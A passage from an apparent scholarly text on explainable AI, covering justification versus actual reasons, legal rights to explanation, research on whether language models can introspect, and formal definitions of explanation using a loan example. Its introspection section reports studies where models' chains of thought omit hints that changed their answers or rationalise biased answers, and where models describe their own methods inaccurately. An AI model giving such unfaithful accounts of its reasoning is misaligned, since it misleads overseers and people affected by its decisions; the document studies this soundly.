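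Advocates of justifiability compare it to review by American appeals courts, where a judge checks for errors and asks whether the stated reasons are sound, but doesn't try to discover the trial judge's true motives. The comparison works when everyone presumes that the trial judge acted in good faith, but less well when motives are the issue. Under American employment law, an employer who rejects an applicant because of her race can't escape liability just because there was also a good reason to reject her, and she may try to prove that the stated reason is a pretext. The argument for justifiability seems strongest for a system as a whole and weakest for a person who suspects that something went wrong in her own case.

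### Persuasion without information

Gilpin and colleagues' worry about persuasive systems also applies to justifications. Mueller and colleagues give the example of an appeal to authority, in which a system's makers say they based it on the advice of the country's best physicians. This claim may not be genuine. It may encourage doctors to adopt the system, but it doesn't help them form a *mental model*, meaning a working idea of what the system does and when it is likely to fail.

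Experimental evidence supports this worry. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people make decisions with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were, and showed some of them explanations of its advice. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Person and system together were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the system's confidence.

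This is a serious problem for programs that learn to justify. Training can reward a sentence for resembling human explanations, identifying the class, or pleasing its readers, and a sentence can do all three when the decision is wrong. A program can therefore produce misleading sentences if its training rewards them, even if it is too simple to have deceptive motives, as Zerilli says of the systems he discusses.

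### Accountability and the right to explanation

Accountability is a reason to want justifications, and it also limits which ones are adequate. On a common view in moral philosophy, people are directly responsible for an action only if they were in a position to know what they were doing, under the description that matters. Suppose the lender's program recommends refusing people from a certain postcode, which in effect stands for their race, and a loan officer makes the decision. An officer who follows the recommendation without seeing its basis knows that she is refusing a loan, but has no way to know that she is discriminating. It would be hard to blame her for discriminating, and if the program's developers couldn't have foreseen the problem either, there may be nobody else to blame.

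Telling her the basis of the recommendation gives her a chance to become suspicious, and makes her answerable if she goes ahead. She may disagree with the program because it has different facts, such as an out-of-date income, or because it weighs the same facts differently, for instance by treating a ten-year-old default as decisive. She can settle the disagreement sensibly only if she knows which facts it used and how each one counted.

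This is the main argument for *reason-giving* explainable AI, which would present a system's output the way a person presents an action, by listing the most important considerations for and against it and how much each one counted. Such explanations would look like justifications, but the argument requires motivating reasons, which here loosely means the information that actually determined the recommendation. A good reason for the recommendation that the program hadn't used wouldn't help the officer discover the discrimination.

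Taylor doubts that automated systems can provide such reasons. She argues that people want explanations so they can judge whether a decision was fair, protect their own autonomy by learning what they could change, and assess harm to society. A successful explanation has to identify something that made a difference to the decision, at a level of detail that suits the purpose. Suppose a bank tells her it refused her a mortgage because she lacked a long-term loan history. This is enough if she wants to do better next time, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, she needs to know why loan history counts. It may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may count only because it correlates with wealth.

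That second question asks for a reason, and Taylor argues that it may not make sense to ask an automated system for one, just as it makes no sense to ask a cloud for its reasons for raining. People can ask the company that uses the system, but companies often keep their reasons secret. People also may not be able to find out what made a difference inside a complex system. If people had a right to such explanations, banks would have to disclose far more about automated decisions than anyone demanded of their human managers. Taylor distinguishes between showing that explanations would be good to have and showing that people have a *right* to them, since a right has to be worth the burden it places on others.

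Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to act on, whatever the reasons for its decisions. This makes sense for regulators, who see many decisions, but it offers much less to a single applicant, who can't see a pattern in one refusal. Taylor admits that a developed proposal would still have to show how information about outcomes protects individual autonomy. Her objection about reasons is also weaker against the lender in the loan example, because people wrote its rule and can be asked why a default counts.

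The law has nevertheless moved towards explanation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she had a right to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the assessors had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

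American lenders have worked under a related requirement for decades. When they refuse credit, they must state their main reasons, and the official commentary on the rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Under such a rule, a lender whose program stopped before reading the default could not cite the default, even if it would have justified the refusal.

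## Introspection, or reporting how a decision was made

A lender that has to state the factors it actually considered must first find out what they were. This is easy for the program in the loan example, because its programmer can add code that records in a file each test the program runs or skips. For this applicant, the file would read "low income and short history; default record not read".

Suppose the lender replaces the program with a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Nobody wrote its tests, so there is nowhere to put those lines. The lender can ask the model why it refused the applicant, and it will usually give a sensible answer, but it is hard to find out whether that answer has anything to do with the refusal.

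### Outside readings, logs and self-reports

AI researchers use the word "introspection" for three different things. Hendricks and colleagues' example, "because filter 2 has a high activation", is an *outside reading*, a fact that a person could discover by looking inside the classifier. The field of mechanistic interpretability now produces such readings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as a search for the mechanisms by which a trained network works. Researchers often search by altering or switching off part of the network and watching what happens to the output.

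A *log* is a record that a program writes as it runs. It is faithful only if the programmer put each logging line in the right place. A misplaced line would make the loan program record that it had read the default when it hadn't, even though its decisions were all correct.

A *self-report* is a system's own answer to a question about itself. It counts as introspection only if the process it describes also caused the report.

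An engineer stepping through the program, a log, or a language model that made the loan decision could each produce the sentence "low income and short history; default record not read". The model's sentence could be true by luck. If low income is behind most of its refusals, a model that always gives low income as the reason will usually be right. But it would have given the same answer if it had refused this applicant for some other reason, so she can't learn from the answer why it refused her.

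### Position effects in shoppers and language models

People's accounts of their own choices can have the same defect. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, so position seems to have had a large effect. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and virtually everyone said no when asked whether it could have made a difference.

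Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their choices, and instead cite causes that seem plausible. In related experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation named much the same causes as the people who had been in it.

The main objection is that position was the wrong cause to ask about. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. They would then tend to end up with the pair on the right, but they would have chosen it by judging quality, which is the reason they gave. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller had already objected in 1978 that researchers detect such effects by comparing many people, which no single participant can do. These are good objections to the claim that the shoppers invented their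 reasons, but they don't make the shoppers right to deny that position had any influence.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues, reports a very similar effect in two early language models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The models wrote out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering multiple-choice questions. In some tests, the researchers rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that their right answer was always option A. In others, they added a remark that the user believed a particular answer was right. When the bias pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the bias. The others gave arguments about the question itself, some of which changed the facts to fit the wrong answer.

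Companies have since trained *reasoning models* to write much longer chains of thought. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as evidence about whether reasoning traces are self-reports that reflect inner states.

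This method relies on the but-for test. The researchers know that the hint mattered because the model gave a different answer without it. That makes the omissions hard to dispute, but the method only detects causes that researchers can add or remove and that change the answer on their own. It would miss the low income in the loan example, because raising the income doesn't reverse the refusal.

A chain of thought can be informative even when it is a poor self-report. The model reads its own earlier words as it writes later ones, so the text can be part of the computation, like the intermediate lines of a long multiplication. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out steps, those steps have to appear in the text. Using a hint that gives away the answer requires no such steps, so tests with these hints are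 better evidence about simple influences that a model can use without writing them down than about long calculations.

### How a model added two numbers

The hint experiments examine only the model's inputs and outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other determined that its last digit was 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining these results gave 95.

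When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but nothing in the circuit corresponded to carrying the 1. The model seems to have learned to add by practicing predicting sums, and to describe addition from texts in which people describe it. Nothing in ordinary training forces its description to match the method it uses.

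The comparison is only as reliable as the outside reading of the network, which the researchers got by tracing paths in a simplified copy. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true breakdown into parts. But a reading would have to be very different to show the school method instead of two parallel paths.

### A causal condition for introspection

A model that fails to introspect in these cases might still introspect in others, but researchers needed a testable definition to look for successes. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. Comșa and Shanahan apply this definition to two answers from Google's Gemini models.

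In one case, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and wrote that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan don't count this description as introspection, because the model had learned from many human writers' accounts of their work and was most probably imitating them.

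The other case concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Users of the programming interface can choose it for each conversation, so a model can't learn its current value from training, and human writers have no such setting for it to imitate. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that its recent answers had been consistent and focused, and that its temperature was therefore probably low. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal example of introspection. The temperature affected the earlier text, and the text affected the report. (With a high temperature, the same prompt produced a confused answer denying that the model had such a setting.)

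Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He reads it and correctly says that he has a fever. His temperature has caused an accurate report, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

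They also tested whether models could detect their own temperature setting. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), and then to judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than another model did from the same prompt and sentence.

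### Privileged access

The man with the thermometer lacks *privileged access*, a way of knowing about one's own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour. Song, Lederman and colleagues build privileged access into their definition of introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

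Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, turned the idea into a contest between two models. M1 has to predict its own behaviour, and M2 has to predict M1's. A typical question describes a prompt and asks for the second character of the answer M1 would give, or whether that answer would be an even number. The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers record how M1 actually responds to many prompts.
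2. They train M1 to answer questions about those responses.
3. They train M2 on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour.
4. They test both models on kinds of prompts that they left out of the training.

M1 did better than M2 in every pairing, though it should have had no consistent advantage if it had only its training examples to go on. When M1 was Llama 3.1 70B and M2 was GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, M1's advantage was 17 percentage points. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to a still modest 49.4%, and for some properties, such as the third word of its output, it did no better than guessing the most common answer. When the researchers then changed a model's behaviour with further training, without telling it about the change, its predictions tended to follow the new behaviour. The method failed on longer outputs, such as stories.

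A sceptic in the online discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* suggested that the trained models had merely learned to rephrase the question. A model asked for the third letter of the answer it *would* give can ignore the hypothetical, work out its answer and look at the third letter. A commenter replied that getting this right when other models would answer differently is a minimal kind of introspection. Binder and colleagues also mention this kind of self-simulation as a natural explanation.

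If that is how it works, the result shows privileged access but does little to help explain decisions, because predicting an output is different from knowing what caused it, as with the loan refusal.

Models without special training have done worse. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. In the grammar test, they measured which of two nearly identical sentences a model gave the higher probability, and compared this with its answer when asked which was better English. The probabilities show what the model has learned about the language, so the answers of a model that can introspect should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

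Similar models tend to agree, though, so a model's answers could match its own probabilities best without any introspection. The researchers therefore included pairs of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. After accounting for similarity, they found no evidence that a model's answers matched its own probabilities especially well. The models were good at both tasks, but their answers about grammar seemed to draw on different knowledge than their probabilities did.

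### Concepts injected into a model's activations

Researchers can more easily check a model's report about an internal state if they put the state there themselves. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in 2025. A language model processes each word through many layers, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes at each layer. Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for prompts about other words, and treated the difference as the model's representation of bread. He then added this difference to the activations while the model handled an unrelated prompt. In that prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

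He requires four things of an introspective report:

- *Accuracy*: it describes the internal state correctly.
- *Grounding*: it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- *Internality*: the influence doesn't pass through text that the model has already written. This excludes the temperature example.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't merely put the state into words. A model pushed towards the word "love" may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about itself beforehand.

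Claude Opus 4.1 met Lindsey's standard for success in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. The model had to answer yes, it detected an injection, before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models he tested gave a false alarm. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail. When he didn't explain the set-up and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

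Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to explaining an output. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's earlier reply and then asked whether it had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word appeared, the model tended to say the word was intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. The experiment also shows that such a report can be wrong, because the model claimed to have intended a word that Lindsey had written.

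### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two models whose weights are public, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple."

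They infer that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people invent a story about the content of a real signal. With one setting, Qwen also answered yes fairly often to control questions, which is a reason for some caution about the detection itself. It said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question with the same setting.

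In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how a model detects an injected concept, working mainly with a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain patterns of activity in the later layers push the model to answer "no". Injecting a concept activates patterns in earlier layers that suppress the later ones, allowing the model to answer "yes". The model uses largely separate mechanisms to name the concept. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that leads the model to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Companies train many models to deny having thoughts, and this training seems to hide some of what the models could report.

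Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the most serious criticism in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is odd" are true in exactly the same trials, so the test can't distinguish between them. The researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone and put an odd instruction in the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of the original test, often reported these instructions as injected thoughts. Even when offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell manipulated text from altered activations.

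They also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the models, so success at this task doesn't require access to a model's internal states.

Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access isn't enough, and that there must also be evidence that a model represents its own states *as* its states. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could be very reliable without representing anything as its own state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives a more favourable interpretation of the evidence. It reports that models process information about an injected state and regulate whether to express it before they answer, and argues that this supports a functional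 kind of metacognition.

This last dispute matters less for explaining decisions than it may seem. The loan program's log is the sort of rule that Singh and colleagues describe, and it is all the applicant needs. Whether or not the program represents itself, she needs a report that is accurate, depends on what the program did, and is specific enough to distinguish one test from another. The experiment with odd instructions by Singh and colleagues raises a problem with specificity, because a model that can detect only that something unusual has happened can't report whether her income or her default led to the decision. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes a similar problem with numerical ratings. Altering a model's emotion-related activations changed how it rated its own state, but the ratings weren't specific to the state in question, and asking the question disturbed that state.

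*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some successes at introspection require very little. The researchers gave the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 nine sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked the model which one. They also trained a *probe*, a simple separate classifier, to identify the disturbed sentence from the activations just before the model answered.

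| Stage of OLMo 3's training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens (pieces of words) | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was right 37.2% of the time even on an untrained network with random weights. A strong disturbance evidently leaves an easily read trace throughout the network, so a model that learns to read it need not have any wider access to its own workings. The result also depends heavily on the set-up. When the researchers disturbed a slightly later layer, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

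### Training models to describe their own computations

If ordinary training doesn't reliably produce introspection, developers can try to teach it. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o models to choose between options such as loans or holidays, using randomly generated weights for each feature. The models could then report with some accuracy how much weight they gave each feature, and further training made these reports more accurate. Singh and colleagues consider this well controlled because nobody could guess the random weights from the question. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be reporting knowledge stored during training rather than observing the decision as it happens.

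Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe parts of their own computation, such as which words in a prompt had influenced the answer. Each model explained its own computation better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. Binder and colleagues had found the same advantage for outputs, and this result extends it to causes.

Training on correct reports can also teach a model a shortcut that Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call *causal bypass* in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. The model's report depends on something that correlates with the internal state but has no causal connection with it. Suppose a lender trains a model to report when it has relied on income, and in the training cases it relied on income mostly for young applicants. The model could learn to write "income" whenever the applicant is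 young. Its reports would look accurate until someone tested it on older applicants.

Tang and colleagues found that straightforward training does lead to causal bypass. They instead change the internal value during training and teach the model to report the changed value, so the shortcut no longer gives the right answer. This made reports more accurate, particularly on data unlike the training data. The approach seems the most promising so far because it trains the causal dependence that an explanation needs. But the researchers describe their targets as simple internal signals that should be understood before more complex introspection, and the reasons for a loan refusal are much more complicated.

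As of late 2026, some models can report that researchers have altered their activations, or where they did so, and some can learn to report quantities that researchers trained into them. None of these experiments shows that a model without special training can reliably report why it made an ordinary decision.

### The evidential value of a fluent self-explanation

Suppose the lender's language model refuses the applicant and adds, "We refused you because of your earlier default." Nobody has tested whether its reports depend on its decisions.

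The sentence is good evidence that people commonly treat a default as a reason to refuse a loan, since the model learned from what people write. It is some evidence that her file contains a default, which a clerk can check, and it may point to a sound justification. But it is only about as good as evidence of what led to the refusal as a guess by another model that has read the same file and decision. Such a guess will often be right, because plausible causes are often the real ones. Asking the model that made the decision adds nothing to that guess unless the model has privileged access to its reasons.

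The lender could test the sentence by running the model again with the default removed. If the model now approves the loan, the default mattered. If it refuses again, the lender can't conclude that the default played no part, because even the version of the loan program that checks the default first would refuse her again. Asking the model to explain itself again wouldn't help, since it could repeat the same plausible sentence. The lender would need a log of the decision or a way to examine the model's internal workings directly.

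## What a one-line definition leaves out of a specification

Suppose the lender hires a programmer to automate its explanations, and her only instruction is the Josephsons' definition, "An explanation is an assignment of causal responsibility." She has the loan program, its logs and the applicant's file, but she still can't start, because a *specification* has to state what a program receives, what it should produce and when its output is correct. The definition gives only a rough idea of the output. Miller's definition, an answer to a why-question, adds the question as an input but leaves her with most of the same decisions.

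Other short definitions wouldn't much help someone writing a specification. In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) tabulated definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation" from twelve sources, including the Josephsons and Lewis. They complained that many such definitions are circular or rely on undefined words like "understanding". They define explaining as describing facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to those facts, which avoids the circularity but still leaves "understand" undefined.

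### Seven decisions for the programmer

She first has to specify the explanandum, the outcome to be explained. "The refusal" could mean that the program refused the application, or that it refused the application *at the first test*. If she means the second, a higher income or a longer history would each have been enough alone to prevent it, so each has a responsibility of 1 instead of 1/2, and the default has a responsibility of 0. The choice of explanandum had a larger effect for Kelly and Chockler's images, where explaining the classifier's confidence as well as its label took more than ten times as many pixels as explaining the label alone.

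Responsibility also depends on which variables the model includes, and the definition doesn't list them. Whether the default counts as a cause depends on whether the model includes the order of the checks. Whoever writes the specification also has to choose a level of description. "Low income" is a yes-or-no fact in this example, but the lender presumably got it by comparing an amount with a threshold. If the model included the amount, the applicant could learn how far she fell short. A model of every instruction in the processor would probably be useless to her.

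A why-question can contrast what happened with an alternative, called a foil, but the definition doesn't say which foil to use. The programmer could let applicants choose one from a menu on the request form, or assume that everyone means "Why was I rejected rather than approved?" The assumption is easier to implement. But an applicant who wants to know why she was rejected when her neighbour was approved might then be told about her short credit history, which doesn't explain the difference because her neighbour's is short too.

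A one-line definition also leaves out what the explainee already knows. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, recall a 1983 BBC interview in which a reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman said that a proper answer depended on the reporter's background, and that any answer could lead to further questions. The lender's clerk needs a shorter answer if she already knows part of the file. The programmer can store a profile for each kind of reader, ask readers what they know, or send everyone the same letter and accept that it will suit some of them badly.

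The Josephsons' sentence specifies only the relevance relation, by admitting only causes. The why-question definition leaves that relation open, so Kitcher and Salmon could argue that, under it, any truth explains any other. If the programmer admits only causes, the letter will cite the low income and the short history. If she admits grounds for the decision, it may cite the default, and if she admits purposes, it may cite the lender's wish to avoid bad debts.

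Even with all this settled, several answers may be correct, and the programmer needs a rule for choosing among them. For this applicant, a rule of sending the shortest answer would pick the default, which guarantees a refusal by itself, over the two facts that the program actually used. A rule of sending the facts behind the first test that led to a refusal would pick the right two, but she can't apply it without the log.

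Finally, she needs a test of correctness. She could check an explanation against the program's inputs and outputs, against the log, or against what applicants can do after reading it. The claim that a default guarantees a refusal passes the first test, but the claim that the program refused *because* it read the default fails the second, even though applicants may find it plausible. Researchers test the faithfulness of explanations of image classifiers by scrambling the classifier's parameters, covering pixels, or retraining the classifier without those pixels. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a method can likewise pass some of these tests and fail others.

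Even if she makes all seven decisions, there may be no program that can satisfy the resulting specification, because impossibility theorems rule out some combinations of requirements. But nobody can say whether a program has failed until she makes them.

### One refusal under ten specifications

*Shapley values* add another set of answers. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members, and tools such as SHAP use them to divide a program's output among its inputs. The calculation needs a *value function*, *v*, which gives the output when only some of the facts are present. A fact's Shapley value is the average, over every order in which one could add the facts, of

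*v*(the earlier facts and this one) − *v*(the earlier facts)

The baseline is an applicant without a low income, a short history or a default, and *v* is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The three facts can be added in six orders. The default changes the decision to a refusal in the four orders where it comes first or second. In the other two, the low income and the short history both come before it, and whichever of them comes second changes the decision. The values are therefore 4/6, or 2/3, for *D* and 1/6 each for *L* and *S*.

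Unlike degrees of responsibility, these numbers are shares of a total. They add up to 1, the difference between this applicant's refusal and the baseline's approval. The default's share is four times that of the low income, even though the program never read the default.

A different baseline gives different numbers. Suppose that *v* is instead the probability of refusal when the unknown facts are equally likely to hold or not. An applicant about whom nothing is known then has a 5/8 chance of refusal, which leaves 3/8 to divide among the three facts. The default gets 5/24, and the other two facts get 1/12 each. With the approved neighbour as the baseline, the low income and the default get 1/2 each and the short history gets 0. The baseline plays much the same role as a foil, so a programmer who keeps the tool's preset baseline has chosen a foil without noticing.

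The table gives the answers for this applicant, and for an otherwise identical case in which the program checks the default first.

| What the programmer specifies | Income and history checked first | Default checked first |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, facts and decision only | *L* 1/2, *S* 1/2, *D* 1/2 | same |
| Responsibility, order of checks included | *L* 1/2, *S* 1/2, *D* 0 | *L* 0, *S* 0, *D* 1/2 |
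| Shapley values, all three facts absent as baseline | *L* 1/6, *S* 1/6, *D* 2/3 | same |
| Shapley values, average of all eight combinations as baseline | *L* 1/12, *S* 1/12, *D* 5/24 | same |
| "Why?": smallest sets that guarantee refusal | {*D*} or {*L*, *S*} | same |
| "Why not approved?": smallest sets whose change can reverse it | {*D*, *L*} or {*D*, *S*} | same |
| Contrast with the neighbour, inputs and outputs only | *D* and *L* | same |
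| Contrast with the neighbour, order of checks included | *L* | *D* |
| Justification, if people with a default repay less often | *D* | same |
| Log | *L* and *S* found, *D* not read | *D* found, *L* and *S* not read |

Every entry is correct by its own specification. Depending on the row, the default is the most important fact, one of three equally important facts, or irrelevant, so a lender with something to hide could choose the row that suits it best. The seven rows marked "same" do not depend on what the program did on this occasion, so the applicant cannot learn from any of them which test she failed.

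### Definitions with slots

Some of the better attempts to fill these gaps come from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system has to do and how well. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) treat explainability as a quality that a customer can ask for, like security. Their definition includes a variable for most of what the customer must specify. A piece of information explains *X* with respect to an aspect *Y*, for a target group *G* in a context *C*, if processing it in *C* makes any representative of *G* understand *X* with respect to *Y*. A system is explainable if there is some means of producing such information. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) concludes from this that a system is explainable only in certain aspects and to certain groups.

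For the loan, *X* could be the refusal, *Y* could be how the program reached it, *G* could be refused applicants, and *C* could be a letter read at home without help. If *Y* becomes "whether the lender had good grounds", the same definition calls for a justification. This improves on a one-line definition because two people with different *Y*s in mind can now see that they disagree. But the definition's test of correctness is whether people understand. It has no separate slot for a foil, though one could write it into *Y*, and no rule for choosing when several pieces of information would all work.

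Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare this definition with three later ones and combine them. They make several changes:

- An explanation only has to *contribute* to understanding, since one message rarely settles everything a person wants to know.
- The aspect becomes part of the explanandum.
- The definition gains a goal, such as the customer's trust.
- The system that explains may differ from the system that needs explaining. In their example, Bob fails to get coffee from a smart machine, and an app on his phone later tells him that the machine was still cleaning itself.

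A final version adds that the information must be provably correct and that its contribution must be measurable. Information counts as correct if it follows from provably correct models of the system and its context. This excludes false statements, such as a letter saying that the program read the default, but not misleading true ones. A letter saying only that a default is enough for a refusal is true and follows from the rule, yet it would lead most applicants to believe that the default counted against them.

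Leue and colleagues also concede that a model of the context can't be completely correct, because it idealises, and that there is no uniform definition of understanding. They use one from Timo Speith and colleagues, who hold that people understand an explanandum if they have one or more abilities related to understanding it. This helps because abilities can be observed. For example, the programmer could ask applicants to predict whether a higher income alone would have got them the loan. But the definition leaves open which abilities count and how well people must do, so "measurably" is still undefined. The support for the added requirements is also thin. It comes from a literature analysis and two imagined traffic scenarios, with no test on users.

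### A formal theory of knowing why

One can also try to do without the psychological notion. Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, start from Aristotle's distinction between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *why*. In Aristotle's example, we can deduce that the planets are near from the fact that they don't twinkle. But they don't twinkle *because* they are near, so the deduction gives only knowledge-that, and the reverse one gives knowledge-why. (This is the flagpole problem, more than two thousand years earlier.)

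Their formal version, which builds on work by Alexander Bochman, is a *causal system* with three parts:

- causal rules, such as "rain causes a wet road";
- external premises, which need no explanation within the field in question;
- observations.

Explanations must follow the rules forward from the external premises. Suppose that clouds always bring rain, that a sprinkler runs whenever there are no clouds, and that either rain or the sprinkler wets the road. Someone who sees rain can infer that there are clouds and therefore that the sprinkler is off. This inference gives only knowledge-that, because it goes from an effect, rain, back to its cause, clouds.

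Everything here is exact enough to program, and it gives the direction that the deductive model lacked. It still doesn't settle the loan case. Turn the earlier equations for *T* (the first test succeeds), *F* (the program finds a default) and the refusal into causal rules, and let the applicant's three facts be external premises. The low income and the short history then explain the refusal through *T*, as they should. But the default explains it too:

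1. If *T* holds, *T* explains the refusal.
2. If *T* doesn't hold, the default explains *F*, and *F* explains the refusal.
3. One of these must be the case, and the theory allows explanations to combine by cases.
4. So the default alone is enough for knowledge-why about the refusal.

By the same reasoning, the system can count as knowing why the road is wet without knowing the weather. The theory is meant to identify the knowledge people need to predict the effects of interventions, so this isn't a mistake in it. To answer an applicant who asks what happened in her own case, the programmer would have to add a definition of an actual cause.

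The theory also has an informal part. Eelink and colleagues write that external premises need no further explanation "by agreement". If the lender and the applicant agree that her default needs no further explanation, it is a premise. If she replies that she defaulted because her income was low, the programmer needs another rule. The logic has no rule for who has to agree or when the applicant may ask for more.

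### A feature that predicts nothing

An exact formula can still fail to answer the question that people bring to it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show this with a very small example. A model has to predict *Y* from two features. The second feature, *X*₂, is independent of *Y*, and the first is

*X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂

The best linear model adds the two features, because *X*₁ + *X*₂ = *Y*. If *X*₁ is 5 and *X*₂ is 2, then *Y* is 7. *X*₂ alone gives no information about *Y*, but the model needs it to remove an unwanted part of *X*₁.

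Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need the patient's age to classify a reading as high. Many popular methods assign some importance to suppressors, including LIME, SHAP, gradient-based methods, and counterfactual explanations. Shapley values can too, depending on the value function. The usual test of faithfulness is to remove a feature and check whether the predictions get worse. This doesn't catch the problem, because the predictions do get worse without *X*₂.

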